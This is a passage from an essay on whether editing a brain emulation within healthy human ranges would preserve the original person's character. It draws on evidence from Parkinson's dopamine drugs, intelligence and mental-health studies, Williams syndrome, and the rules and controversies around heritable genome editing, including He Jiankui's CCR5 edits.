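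The bundle should also come from one person, because degeneracy means that an average of several people's working settings can fail. Even a bundle from one donor would have to work with everything the engineer left unchanged. Copying more of the donor's parameters eventually reduces the number of mismatches, but it also replaces more of the original person. Halfway through, the emulation would be a new mixture of two people. Copying everything would replace the person who was supposed to benefit with a copy of the donor.

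The third option is to emulate the exceptional thinker. If the copy is accurate, it passes both the single-parameter test and the joint test, because all the values have already worked together in a living person. The engineer does not need to know which traits cause the ability, or whether dendrites matter more than pruning. This is the best of the three options for a project like Salamon's, which wants capable emulated researchers whose characters people already know. Such a project could choose a gifted person with a long record of decent behaviour and run the emulation without edits.

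Emulating a great mathematician does not help someone else become better at mathematics, just as hiring one would not. Without deliberate edits, emulation cannot produce a mind more able than that of the most able person who agrees to a scan, although copies could run faster or work together. Avoiding such edits removes only one source of danger, because errors in the scan or the model could also alter the mind. The copy would also have the donor's weaknesses.

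### Whether high intelligence harms mental health

If high intelligence often came with depression or anxiety, copying it might bring those problems too. A 2018 survey by Ruth Karpinski and colleagues seemed to support this concern. It covered 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who score in the top 2 per cent on an intelligence test. More than a quarter reported being diagnosed with a mood disorder such as depression, and a fifth with an anxiety disorder. The researchers compared these figures with national rates of about a tenth for each.

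But most people who qualify for Mensa never join, and those who do may not be typical. Suppose that people who qualify have mood disorders at the ordinary rate of 10 per cent, but that those with a disorder are three times as likely to join and answer a survey about health. Among every 100 qualified people, the 10 with a disorder would supply as many respondents as 30 of the others, so the rate in the survey would be 30 out of 120, or 25 per cent. That is close to the reported figure, even though intelligence has no effect on mood in this example.

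Camille Williams and colleagues avoided this problem in 2022 by using UK Biobank, whose participants did not join because of their intelligence. They compared about 16,000 people with high scores for general ability with a much larger group in the ordinary range. The high scorers' odds of general anxiety and of post-traumatic stress disorder were each about 30 per cent lower. They were no more likely to have any of the other mental disorders studied, but they had more allergies.

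UK Biobank is also biased, because its volunteers tend to be better off than the average Briton and people with severe mental illness may be less willing to take part. *Structural brain imaging correlates of general intelligence in UK Biobank* describes UK Biobank's original mental tests as relatively unreliable, so some of the high scorers were probably less able than they appeared, which would make any difference between the groups look smaller. UK Biobank is still much better evidence than the Mensa survey, because it recruited both groups in the same way. It gives no reason to expect that a person with naturally high intelligence will have worse mental health.

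But an edited emulation would not have acquired its ability naturally. The high scorers in UK Biobank also reported fewer stressful and traumatic experiences, which may partly explain their lower anxiety. Raising the IQ of an anxious person's emulation by 20 points would leave its memories of such experiences in place, so it might not reduce the anxiety at all. Neither study followed anyone through such a change.

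## Dopamine drugs and changes of motive at normal levels

An edited emulation could remain healthy and intelligent but have different desires from the person it copies. The closest human evidence about this risk comes from Parkinson's disease. Doctors treat it by bringing dopamine signalling back towards normal, and some patients then develop desires they did not have before.

### Compulsive behaviour during treatment

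Parkinson's disease kills neurons that release dopamine, a chemical messenger that helps the brain start movements and learn from rewards. Patients become slow, stiff and shaky. Doctors can prescribe levodopa, which surviving neurons turn into dopamine, or dopamine agonists, which act directly on dopamine receptors. Both kinds of drug help patients move, but some patients also start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. Doctors call these problems impulse-control disorders.

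Researchers in the DOMINION study, the largest survey of these disorders, assessed 3,090 patients once each at clinics in the United States and Canada. *Impulse control disorders and dyskinesias in Parkinson's disease* (Voon, Napier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 13.6 per cent had at least one impulse control disorder. Compulsive buying affected 5.7 per cent, gambling 5 per cent, binge eating 4.3 per cent and compulsive sexual behaviour 3.5 per cent, and some patients had more than one. Among patients taking dopamine agonists, 17.1 per cent had a disorder, compared with 6.9 per cent of those not taking them. If the drugs caused the whole difference, about one agonist user in ten had a disorder because of them.

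A survey of this kind cannot prove that agonists cause these disorders, because doctors choose who gets which drug. They tend to give agonists to younger patients, who were also more prone to the disorders. But the link with agonists remained after the researchers allowed for age and other risk factors, such as smoking and a family history of gambling problems. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found almost the same rates as this survey among 470 patients in Luxembourg, at 15.4 per cent with agonists and 6.9 per cent without.

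The disease alone does not seem to produce the compulsions. According to *Dopaminergic Neurotransmission in Patients With Parkinson's Disease and Impulse Control Disorders*, patients who have not yet started treatment have these disorders no more often than healthy people. The drugs also seem to cause them in people who do not have Parkinson's. Doctors prescribe agonists for some pituitary tumours, and *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders in patients* combines studies of 1,247 people. Those who took agonists had 2.4 times the odds of an impulse-control disorder compared with those who did not. The excess was clear for compulsive sexual behaviour but uncertain for gambling and shopping.

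Surveys also understate how many patients have a problem at some point, because they miss those who have already recovered or have yet to fall ill. For *Longitudinal analysis of impulse control disorders in Parkinson disease* (2018), Jean-Christophe Corvol's team assessed 411 French patients annually for up to five years. Of the 306 who began without a disorder, 94 developed one. Adjusting for patients followed for less than five years, the team estimated the five-year risk at 51.5 per cent for those who had ever taken an agonist and 12.4 per cent for those who had not. The second figure is very uncertain because, as MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought* reports, only four of the new cases were in people who had never taken an agonist. The team also identified cases from a single item on a standard rating scale, so it may have counted milder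 problems than DOMINION did.

Doctors prescribed the newer agonists for several years before recognising the problem. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson's disease* suggests that this was because few patients mention such behaviour unless asked, and many play it down even then. People who tested an edited emulation by asking how it felt might miss a change of motive in the same way.

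### Too much dopamine in one region and enough in another

The most popular explanation, the overdose hypothesis, concerns the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that receives much of its dopamine. The upper, or dorsal, part helps control movement and switch between tasks. The lower, or ventral, part helps people learn which things are rewarding and notice when that changes.

Vaillancourt, Schonfeld and colleagues explain in *Dopamine Overdose Hypothesis* why the two parts of the striatum need different doses. The neurons that supply the dorsal part die first. In early Parkinson's disease, scans show that the dorsal part has lost almost half its normal dopamine activity and the ventral part has lost none. A pill affects both parts, so a dose that suits the dorsal striatum may be far too much for the ventral striatum.

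Suppose the disease has lowered dopamine to 50 per cent of its healthy level in the dorsal part and 95 per cent in the ventral part. A dose that adds 45 percentage points to both raises the dorsal part to 95 and the ventral part to 140. A smaller dose that adds 20 raises them to 70 and 115. No dose can bring both to 100, because the disease has lowered dopamine by different amounts in the two parts. A dose that added 27.5 would bring their average to 100, so someone who measured only the average would think the treatment was perfect.

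Experiments with patients on and off their medication support this account. In a reversal-learning task, a person learns which of two patterns usually brings a reward, and then the experimenter swaps them without saying so. Vaillancourt and colleagues describe a study in which 15 patients did this task and a simpler one whose rewards never changed. They learned the fixed rewards better on levodopa than off it, but adapted less well to the swap. In another experiment, levodopa disturbed activity during reversal learning in the ventral striatum but not in the dorsal striatum.

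Levodopa also made patients more impulsive in a laboratory gambling task, according to *Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, and the effect disappeared when the same patients stopped taking it. *Clinical implications for dopaminergic and functional neuroimage research in cognitive symptoms* cites evidence that medication impairs reward learning early in the disease but not later. The hypothesis predicts this because the ventral striatum eventually loses dopamine as well, and the medication then no longer gives it too much.

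### How weaker learning from losses can create a desire

Dopamine neurons fire in a burst when something turns out better than expected and pause when it turns out worse. The pause teaches a person to avoid repeating a mistake. As *The neurobiology of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease* explains, a dopamine agonist keeps stimulating some receptors during the pause, so the brain may not register it. A gambler on the drug would still learn from wins but less from losses.

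A simple model shows how much difference this could make. Suppose a person keeps a running estimate of what a bet is worth and moves it towards each result, by a fraction g after a win and a fraction l after a loss. The estimate settles where the upward and downward moves balance:

V = (g p W − l (1 − p) L) / (g p + l (1 − p))

Here p is the chance of winning, W is the amount won and L is the amount lost. A £1 bet with a one in ten chance of an £8 profit loses 10p on average, and a person who learns equally from wins and losses (l = g) will settle on that value. If learning from losses falls by 20 per cent, the person comes to value the bet at a gain of about 10p. If it falls by half, they come to value it at a gain of 64p.

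Real gamblers also remember their bank balances, so the model exaggerates how easily the drug could mislead them. Still, a modest change in one learning rate can make a person like a bad bet they used to dislike, without damaging their memory or reasoning. Nobody has established a healthy range for this learning rate, but healthy people vary in how strongly they respond to losses, and a fall of 20 per cent might well stay within that variation.

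### Why only some patients change

Many patients who take the drugs never develop a compulsion, although their dorsal striatum is also more damaged than their ventral striatum. The overdose hypothesis has trouble explaining this. *Unlucky punches* (Theis, Probst and colleagues, 2021) proposes that some people are vulnerable before treatment starts. It cites a study of 31 untreated patients, 11 of whom developed symptoms over an average of 32 months. Before treatment, those 11 had fewer dopamine transporters in parts of the striatum, including the right ventral striatum. Transporters clear away released dopamine, so each burst lasts longer when there are fewer of them.

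Theis and colleagues suggest that the ventral striatum in such people has adapted to a weak supply of dopamine, which makes it easy to overdose. This vulnerability need not come from Parkinson's disease, since healthy people with impulsive personalities also tend to have fewer dopamine transporters. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients, found that those with compulsions were more likely to have had an impulsive personality before they became ill. The drug may have strengthened a tendency these patients already had.

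A mismatch between damaged and healthy regions cannot explain the pituitary patients' compulsions, because their disease does not destroy the dorsal striatum. Overstimulating the ventral striatum may be enough to cause the behaviour, and Parkinson's disease may only make overstimulation harder for doctors to avoid.

The drugs are therefore an imperfect test of the range rule. If the hypothesis is right, the signal in the ventral striatum exceeds the healthy range, and an engineer who checked each region separately would have rejected the change. Levodopa is closer than an agonist to a pure restoration of dopamine, and its record is better. DOMINION linked it to compulsions, but the French team found no strong association. Agonists differ from a normal dopamine signal in timing as well as strength, because they keep receptors active when those receptors would be inactive in a healthy brain.

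The drugs therefore show that an engineer could easily believe a change was within the range when it was not, though they do not show that a change within the range in every respect will alter a person's motives. A list of healthy ranges with one entry for dopamine would have missed the problem. An adequate list would need entries for each region, the relation between regions and the depth of the pauses. An emulation's editor would at least have more control than a doctor, because software can change one region without changing its neighbour.

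### One dose, different results

The best dopamine level also seems to differ between people. Researchers often describe mental performance as an inverted U that peaks at a middle level of dopamine and falls on either side. If the curve is symmetrical, raising a person's level by an amount d helps only if they start more than d/2 below their own peak. Someone who starts closer to the peak overshoots it and performs worse than before, and someone already above the peak also gets worse.

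The best-known evidence for this in healthy people comes from an experiment on COMT, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, which Venkata Mattay and colleagues published in 2003. COMT matters most in the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead used for planning and holding things in mind. People who inherit two copies of a fast version of the enzyme, called val, probably have less dopamine there than people who inherit two copies of a slow version, called met.

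Mattay and colleagues gave volunteers amphetamine, which increases dopamine signalling, or a placebo, and scanned them during a memory task with several levels of difficulty. In people with two val copies, the prefrontal cortex worked more efficiently on amphetamine at every level. People with two met copies gained nothing at the easier levels, and at the hardest level their prefrontal cortex worked less efficiently and they made more mistakes. The inverted U predicts this difference between the groups.

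But only a handful of the volunteers had two met copies, and later research has not supported the result well. In 2013 Margaret Wardle and colleagues repeated the behavioural tests with a much larger group and did not find that the drug's effect depended on COMT in this way. A 2010 study by Ajna Hamidovic and colleagues partly supported the original result, finding that amphetamine improved sustained attention mainly in people with the fast version. The simpler claim that COMT affects thinking has also weakened. In 2008 Jennifer Barnett and colleagues combined the available studies and found little if any association between the variant and performance on cognitive tests.

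An engineer probably can't rely on a single gene to tell where someone is on the curve. But the idea that each person has their own optimum does not depend on COMT. Vaillancourt and colleagues describe another experiment, in which levodopa improved the learning of movement sequences only in patients with a particular variant of a dopamine-receptor gene. That result also needs replication. In the citalopram experiment, the drug changed the moral judgements of only the more empathic people, which suggests that serotonin's effects also differ from person to person.

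If the best dopamine level varies from person to person, copying a brilliant donor's level could make an emulation worse at thinking. That level might suit the donor's receptors and transporters but be too high for the recipient's. Both levels would be healthy, so an engineer could not use a table of healthy ranges to choose between them.

### Williams syndrome and the balance between regions

Williams syndrome may be another case in which a changed balance in the brain alters what people want. Deacon attributed the unusual friendliness of people with the syndrome to frontal signals overpowering those from the back of the cortex, which is shrunken. In Yudkowsky's retelling, these frontal signals keep drawing a child's attention to people and speech.

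Brain scans support part of this. In 2004 Allan Reiss and colleagues found that people with Williams syndrome had less grey matter in visual areas at the back of the brain, and relatively more in some regions involved in emotion and social behaviour, including parts of the frontal lobes.

Other evidence contradicts Deacon's idea that frontal signals are too strong. In 2005, Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues scanned people with Williams syndrome while they looked at threatening pictures. The amygdala, a region that helps to detect danger, responded less than usual to threatening faces but more than usual to threatening scenes. This fits their behaviour well, since many people with the syndrome do not fear strangers but have strong fears of other things, such as loud noises. The orbitofrontal cortex, a frontal area that normally helps to regulate the amygdala, did not interact with it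 in the usual way, which suggests that frontal control over social fear is weak or misdirected.

Genetic research also suggests an explanation other than size. The deletion removes one copy of about 26 genes, and one of them, GTF2I, seems to affect sociability. In 2019 Boaz Barak and colleagues deleted the mouse version from certain neurons of the forebrain. The mice became unusually sociable and had less myelin, the insulation that speeds signals along nerve fibres. A drug that promotes myelin brought their social behaviour back towards normal. People with an extra copy of the same stretch of chromosome, by contrast, often have severe anxiety about strangers or about separation from their parents.

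A changed balance between brain regions could still be part of the explanation, but that balance would have to include the speed and strength of the connections between them. An engineer who corrected only the sizes of the regions might leave the behaviour unchanged. Williams syndrome is also a poor example of a change within the human range, because people with it have one copy of these genes and nearly everyone else has two, so a check on gene copies would detect it. But it does show that a biological change can make someone much friendlier and less wary without making them cruel or psychotic. If a cautious person's emulation became this trusting, they would have good reason to say that it was no longer like them.

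### Would greater intelligence change a person more?

Some writers see such cases as a reason not to enhance emulations. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, considers a plan to improve a faithful emulation step by step until it exceeds any human, in the hope that it keeps human values. The author objects that small biochemical changes already alter personality and thinking, and that making someone much smarter would be a far larger intervention. The author also expects the effects to be harder to interpret than those of changing an artificial system whose makers control its design.

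The post lists several small changes of this kind. Common antidepressants alter emotional responses, tranquillisers such as Valium impair memory formation, and lack of sleep disrupts learning. It also cites the COMT variant, the weakest item on the list because that research has replicated poorly.

The author distinguishes a brain's moment-to-moment signalling from the rules by which it learns, and considers the signalling fairly robust because patients who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The learning rules seem much more sensitive to chemistry. An emulation with slightly wrong rules would still make sense when it talked, but over time it might drift away from the original person, as somebody might after years on a drug. According to Theis and colleagues, compulsions can appear anywhere from three months to ten years after dopamine treatment begins, as one might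 expect if the drug changes what patients learn from each win and loss.

But the objection wrongly assumes that interventions have a single measure of size and that a larger one must disturb character more. A drug reaches every region that has receptors for it, and dopamine drugs act on the system through which people learn what to want. An edit that improved short-term memory might involve far more neurons and affect motives less. Raising IQ by 45 points might also take only small changes to each of many parameters, as in the example with 25 traits. This reply is weakened by the fact that nobody knows which parameters to change. Until someone does, an engineer cannot promise that an edit to raise intelligence will avoid the systems that govern motives, so the author's caution is reasonable.

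About 83 per cent of the agonist users in DOMINION had no disorder, so most patients who take these drugs are not compulsive at any one time. That may not hold over five years, because the French study put the risk over that period at about half. These studies also count only problems serious enough to register on a questionnaire or in an interview. They would miss a patient who became a little less generous or a little more fond of risk, so nobody knows how many patients had smaller changes of character.

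Dopamine drugs do not make people more impulsive in every way. *Pramipexole Increases Go Timeouts but Not No-go Errors in Healthy Volunteers* cites several experiments in which dopamine treatment helped Parkinson's patients resist hasty or misleading responses in reaction tests. A person can become more careful in such tests while becoming less careful with money. Broad tests of self-control might therefore miss the change that mattered most to the person's family.

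### How far the changes reverse

The compulsions often go away. In the French study, they gradually resolved after patients stopped taking agonists, and Theis and colleagues put the share that resolve at about half. Reducing the dose may not be enough. An earlier report on the French patients, *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use with impulse control* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2017), found that compulsions remained common even in people who had cut their dose by more than half.

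Kon, Ueno and colleagues (2018), in *The factors associated with impulse control behaviors in Parkinson's disease*, followed 30 Japanese patients with compulsive behaviour for two years, and 18 recovered. Earlier studies had found recovery rates between 40 and 73 per cent. Kon and colleagues found no difference in medication changes between those who recovered and those who did not, so their figures do not show that removing a drug restores the earlier person. They also counted anyone who reported no symptoms on a questionnaire as recovered, and people tend to under-report these symptoms.

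Some of what patients learn on the drugs seems to persist after the dose wears off. Voon and colleagues describe scans of patients who had gone without their medication overnight. Those with compulsions still released more dopamine in the ventral striatum than other patients did when they saw pictures related to rewards. The impulsive traits that go with gambling may also remain after the gambling stops. Stopping the drugs can cause a withdrawal syndrome that includes apathy, which Theis and colleagues describe as occurring almost entirely in patients who have had compulsions.

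An emulation's operators could instead restore a copy saved before the edit, which no doctor can do for a patient. That would undo the learning as well as the chemical change, but it would also erase everything else the emulation had learned since. It would help only if somebody noticed that the emulation's motives had changed.

### Healthy motives that are not good ones

The healthy range of motives includes the motives of reckless and cruel people. Lawrence, Brooks and Whone (2013), in *Ventral Striatal Dopamine Synthesis Capacity Predicts Financial Extravagance in Parkinson's Disease*, describe a tendency towards disinhibition that varies continuously from person to person and raises the risk of addiction and gambling. No natural boundary separates adventurous people from reckless ones. In the Spanish study, 1.6 per cent of the comparison group, who did not have Parkinson's disease, had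 an impulse-control disorder.

Engineers could exclude people with a diagnosed disorder from the reference sample, but many people with bad motives have no disorder. If engineers excluded them too, they would be choosing the range by moral judgement, and they could not use medical measurements to decide where to stop. They would also need to know which brain parameters made those people behave badly, and a swindler's dopamine levels may be the same as an honest person's.

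Even if a range contained only good people, staying within it would not preserve a particular person's character. Suppose the range for self-restraint runs from 2 SD below average to 2 SD above, and an edit moves an emulation from +1.5 to −1.5. The emulation is still within the range, but it differs from its former self by 3 SD. Only about 3 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of people differ by at least that much, because the difference between two people has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.4.

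A limit based on the person's own history would catch this edit. If people's scores a few years apart have a correlation r, the standard deviation of the change is √(2(1 − r)) SD. If r is 0.8, that is about 0.63 SD, and a change of 3 SD would be nearly five times that.

But a personal limit would also block some changes that people want. Someone who has been anxious all their life may want to become calm, and someone with a violent temper may be glad to lose it. The size of a change does not determine whether the person would accept it. The engineer would have to ask before making the edit, because an emulation that came to enjoy gambling after an edit might see nothing wrong with its new tastes.

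## The rule in embryo editing that allows only common variants

The official guidance closest to the range rule covers heritable genome editing, which means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos so that a child carries the change and can pass it on. In 2017 a committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, proposed that doctors replace a disease-causing gene only with a version that many healthy people already have. Geneticists can compare the DNA of hundreds of thousands of people with their medical records, so this version of the rule is based on far more data than any list of healthy brain parameters.

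### The 2017 criterion and its reasons

The National Academies' *Human Genome Editing* (2017) sets ten conditions for a clinical trial. One allows researchers to convert a gene only to versions that are "prevalent in the population" and "associated with ordinary health with little or no evidence of adverse effects". Researchers must first have shown convincingly that the gene causes or strongly predisposes people to a serious disease. The parents must have no reasonable alternative, and doctors must plan to follow the health of later generations.

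An edit can go wrong if the editing tool alters DNA away from its target, or if the intended change has unforeseen effects. The criterion deals with the second risk. The committee reasoned that giving one more person a variant that is already widespread and known to be harmless is unlikely to have unexpected effects. *Human Genome Editing* adds that such edits would barely affect the human gene pool. The chapter on *Enhancement* describes changing a gene to a version that is rare or absent in humans as "a more radical step".

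Some gene variants are poor targets for editing even though they raise the risk of a disease. The ε4 version of the gene APOE makes Alzheimer's disease more likely, though many carriers never develop it. Nobody is sure why so many people have this version, but it may protect the liver against hepatitis C. The committee advised against editing it because removing the risk might also remove a benefit.

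This rule is much stricter than the range rule, which permits any value found in a healthy person, even a rare one. The committee would let an editor change a gene only from a harmful version to an ordinary one, and it recommended that regulators not authorise trials for purposes other than treating or preventing disease or disability. If the same prevalence standard applied to brains, a value 2 SD above average would probably be too rare to qualify. A shift of 0.6 SD might qualify, which was the size of each change in the bundle of 25 traits that would in theory raise IQ by 45 points.

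### The 2020 version

The National Academy of Medicine and the National Academy of Sciences returned to the subject with Britain's Royal Society and an international commission in *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020). The commission limited the first uses to serious diseases caused by a single gene. Editors could replace the harmful variant only with one that is "common in the relevant population" and known not to cause disease.

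The word "relevant" matters because a variant may be common in Ireland and almost unknown in Japan, and the evidence that it is safe then comes from people with Irish ancestry living in Irish conditions. The requirement about disease is arguably weaker than the 2017 wording, because a variant can be harmful without causing a disease.

The commission wanted editors to be certain that an edit would do no harm, either by itself or through interactions with other genes or the environment. It considered using a common sequence the best available way to achieve this. The reasoning has some merit. If a tenth of a population of a million people carry a variant, it has already occurred alongside 100,000 different sets of other genes. A common variant has therefore passed something like a joint test with many combinations of genes, but this evidence applies to only one change at a time.

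The commission did not allow every edit that introduces a common variant. Many diseases, such as type 2 diabetes and schizophrenia, are polygenic: hundreds of variants or more each contribute a little to the risk. Editors could in principle replace risky variants with common, less risky ones, but the commission excluded this because the same variants may have other important functions. It also excluded attempts to raise cognitive ability. Most couples at risk of passing on a single-gene disease would not qualify either, because they can use in vitro fertilisation and choose an unaffected embryo. The commission thought 10 to 20 suitable couples would be enough for the first studies.

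### Guidance in 2026

Governments have not moved towards allowing heritable editing. Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026) reports that no country has a law explicitly permitting it. South Africa's health research ethics council included a section on heritable editing in its 2024 guidelines but withdrew it in 2025 after scientists, lawyers and patient advocates objected. A national meeting in October 2026 reached no decision.

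Professional bodies want a longer delay. In the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine's *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium* (2025), three organisations representing the gene and cell therapy field asked for a ten-year worldwide halt to heritable genome editing. They repeated the call six months later in ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Reaffirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025), after news that companies were trying to make the practice acceptable. In *New human embryo editing advances require tough conversations on ethical boundaries* (2026), Knoepfler argued for a temporary moratorium after a Columbia University laboratory reported progress in editing embryos more precisely. Lainie Friedman Ross and Emily Packard Dawson have called for scientific and ethical standards with credible international oversight, according to *Rochester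 bioethicist urges rules before heritable gene editing advances* (2026).

These disputes are mostly about whether anyone should edit embryos for reproduction at all. The common-variant criterion is still the clearest official statement of which intended changes would be least likely to cause harm. The most famous attempt to edit children did not meet this criterion.

### He Jiankui's edits

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls, known as Lulu and Nana, whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Most strains of the virus enter immune cells through a protein called CCR5. Some people have a natural variant of the CCR5 gene, delta-32, which lacks 32 letters of DNA. People who inherit two copies have no working CCR5 on their cells and strongly resist those strains. About 1 per cent of people of European descent have two copies,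 but the variant is very rare in China.

He used the editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 to cut the gene in the embryos and left each cell to repair the cut, rather than writing in delta-32. Such repair adds or removes letters unpredictably. According to the data he presented, one of Nana's copies of the gene lost 4 letters and the other gained 1. One of Lulu's copies lost 15 letters, and the other was unchanged. Nobody had seen these changes in a person before or tested what they did.

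Cells read the letters of a gene in groups of three. A loss of 4 letters or a gain of 1 shifts every group that follows and garbles the rest of the protein, as the natural loss of 32 does. Nana's cells therefore probably make no working CCR5, although the garbled part differs from that of the natural variant. A loss of 15 letters removes five groups and leaves the rest readable, so Lulu's shortened protein might still work. Her other copy was intact, so HIV could probably infect her cells even if the shortened protein didn't work. The editing may also have reached only some of the cells in each embryo. Wits University notes that there is no proof the experiment protected anyone.

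According to Scientific American's *Gene Editing Humans*, He Jiankui believed that he had followed the 2017 guidelines, but he had plainly broken several of their conditions. The ordinary version of CCR5 does not cause a disease, and doctors already had reliable ways to stop a father with HIV from infecting his child. *The Likely Future of Heritable Human Genome Editing* (Foong, 2025) reports that He Jiankui served three years in jail and has since resumed gene-editing research without support from the Chinese government.

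He Jiankui could have argued that his edits were within the human range because healthy people already lack working CCR5. That argument fits the result he hoped for, but the DNA he produced was outside the range. An engineer could make the same mistake with an emulation. Suppose a donor's neurons fire less often because they have many potassium channels, and the engineer slows the recipient's neurons by removing sodium channels instead. The firing rates would match, but the cells would work differently and might fail under different kinds of stress.

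### The cost of the natural deletion

Even if He had produced delta-32 exactly, the twins would have acquired a variant with a known drawback. CCR5 helps immune cells reach infected tissue, including the brain. In 2006 William Glass and colleagues compared Americans who had fallen ill with West Nile virus with people who had not. About 1 per cent of the comparison group had two copies of delta-32, versus about 4 per cent of the white patients in one state and 8 per cent in another. Later research indicated that the deletion raises the risk of symptoms in people who catch the virus, but not the risk of catching it.

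A person with two copies of the variant who is never exposed to West Nile virus could pass every medical examination. The harm depends on the environment, so a variant that has done well in one country may be a worse choice in another. Similarly, the crab circuits looked alike at ordinary temperatures but failed in different ways when heated.

In June 2019, Xinzhu Wei and Rasmus Nielsen claimed to have found a much larger harm. Using data from more than 400,000 people in UK Biobank, they reported that people with two copies of delta-32 were about 21 per cent more likely to die before the age of 76. Other researchers could not reproduce the result. The genetic marker that Wei and Nielsen had used to detect the deletion missed some people with two copies, so such people seemed rarer among the volunteers than they should have been, as if some had died before they could join. Wei and Nielsen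 retracted the paper that October, and analyses that identified the deletion more accurately found no clear effect on lifespan.

The retraction removed the evidence for a large effect on survival, but it did not affect the West Nile findings or show that the variant has no other harmful effects. About 4,000 of 400,000 volunteers would have two copies. If 3 per cent of them died during the study, that would be about 120 deaths. Chance alone would typically change that number by about 11, or 9 per cent, so researchers could not reliably detect a true 5 per cent increase in deaths. "Little or no evidence of adverse effects" can therefore mean either that a variant is safe or that too few people have it to tell.

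He Jiankui's edits did not reproduce the natural variant, delta-32, and comparing them with a catalogue of human variants would have revealed this before the pregnancy. The comparison would not have revealed the drawbacks of delta-32 itself, which is in the catalogue and would have passed. Likewise, an engineer who checked an emulation's parameters against healthy ranges would find values that nobody has, but would not learn the drawbacks of values that people do have.

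### Changing many variants at once

An editor who wanted to prevent a polygenic disease or raise intelligence would have to change many variants together. Visscher, Gyngell and colleagues (2025), in *Heritable polygenic editing*, estimated what this could achieve. They used genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of very large numbers of people to find variants that are more frequent in those with a disease or a high level of some trait. For each disease, they ranked the variants by effect size multiplied by the frequency of the harmful version, so the edits that would help an average person most came first. They then calculated what would happen if an editor gave an embryo two copies of the protective version at up to ten places in the genome.

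The model simply adds the effects together. If pᵢ is the frequency of the harmful version at place i, an average person has 2pᵢ copies of it. If each copy raises the trait by βᵢ, removing them all changes the trait by

change = −Σ 2 pᵢ βᵢ

For example, if 90 per cent of all copies are the harmful version, the average person has 1.8 harmful copies. If each one raises the trait by 0.1 SD, the edit lowers the trait by 0.18 SD on average.

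For diseases, the model converts this change into a risk. In the model, everyone has a hidden liability to the disease, spread along a bell curve, and people become ill if their liability exceeds a threshold. Only the tail of the curve lies beyond the threshold, so a moderate shift can prevent most cases. The last column of the table shows roughly how far the curve would have to move to produce each predicted reduction.

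| Disease | Lifetime risk without editing | Predicted risk after ten edits | Shift in liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 5% | 0.6% | 0.9 SD |
| Schizophrenia | 1% | 0.1% | 0.8 SD |
| Type 2 diabetes | 10% | 0.2% | 1.6 SD |
| Coronary artery disease | 6% | 0.2% | 1.3 SD |
| Major depression | 15% | 9% | 0.3 SD |

Each of these shifts would give an average person a level of risk that some people already have. About one person in 18, for example, has a liability to diabetes at least 1.6 SD below average. But the model predicts that only five edits would lower LDL cholesterol, the kind that clogs arteries, by about 5 SD. If the trait followed a bell curve, about one person in 3.5 million would naturally have a level that low. This prediction is hard to take literally, because British adults average about 3.6 mmol per litre with an SD of about 0.9, so a fall of 5 SD would put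 the average adult below zero. Visscher and colleagues convert the fall to 2 mmol per litre, which is possible but much less than 5 of those SDs. An additive model may fail for large changes even if it works well for small ones.

Most of these edits could pass a test that considers each variant separately, because the association studies look mainly at variants that are already common. But some of the largest predicted benefits come from protective variants that few people have, which a strict reading of "prevalent" might rule out. Even an editor who used only common variants would produce a combination that hardly anyone has.

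### Combinations that already exist

To guard against this, Visscher and colleagues suggest allowing only combinations of protective variants that occur naturally today. They calculate that one person in two billion has a particular set of ten variants that protect against Alzheimer's disease, which would mean about four people alive have it. This safeguard is stricter than the 2017 and 2020 rules in one respect, because it tests the edited variants together.

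Four such people probably exist, but they would be little evidence of safety unless somebody found them and examined their health. Their other genes would also differ from the edited child's. And if editors tried to prevent several diseases, they would soon need combinations of variants that nobody has. If a second set of ten variants were equally rare and independent of the first, only about one person in 4 quintillion would have both sets.

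Even when every variant is common, the evidence about a combination shrinks quickly as variants are added. Suppose that 10 per cent of people carry each of ten independent variants, and that researchers study 500,000 people. About 50,000 of them will carry any given variant, 5,000 any given pair and 500 any given three. The chance that any participant carries all ten is about 1 in 20,000. The 2017 criterion relies on a large group of healthy carriers, which usually does not exist for a combination of ten variants.

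Visscher and colleagues answer the safety objection by pointing out that natural reproduction also constantly produces new combinations of variants. But babies conceived naturally rarely inherit so many protective variants together, so their health is weak evidence of safety here too.

### Objections to the predictions

*Nature* published a critical commentary alongside the analysis. *Human embryo editing against disease is unsafe and unproven* (2025) accepts that modelling shows a theoretical route to lower disease risk, but argues that the technology would bring considerable risk for uncertain benefits. Biopolitical Times' *Briefly Noted* objects that scores of countries and an international treaty prohibit using edited embryos to create children.

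Visscher and colleagues' own figures and assumptions give strong reasons for caution. They assume that each variant in their lists causes the effect associated with it. Often it does not, because neighbouring stretches of DNA are usually inherited together, and a harmless variant can be more common in sick people only because it sits next to a harmful one. Editing the harmless variant would achieve nothing. If the top two variants for coronary artery disease were harmless markers, the predicted risk would fall about tenfold instead of 32-fold.

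Most variants also affect more than one trait, which geneticists call pleiotropy. A variant that protects against one disease may raise the risk of another, or may have effects before birth that studies of adults cannot detect. Visscher and colleagues modelled this by assuming that people far from the average on a trait tend to be less healthy or less fertile. On that assumption, a large change in a trait could do substantial harm.

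Their first edit for Alzheimer's disease replaces APOE ε4 with the protective ε2 version, which they predict would lower the risk from 5 to 2.9 per cent. The 2017 committee considered APOE a poor candidate. Having two copies of ε2 also predisposes people to a disorder in which fats build up in the blood, although most people with two copies never develop it. Choosing embryos for their APOE type would lower the risk of Alzheimer's nearly as much, to 3.2 per cent, without editing.

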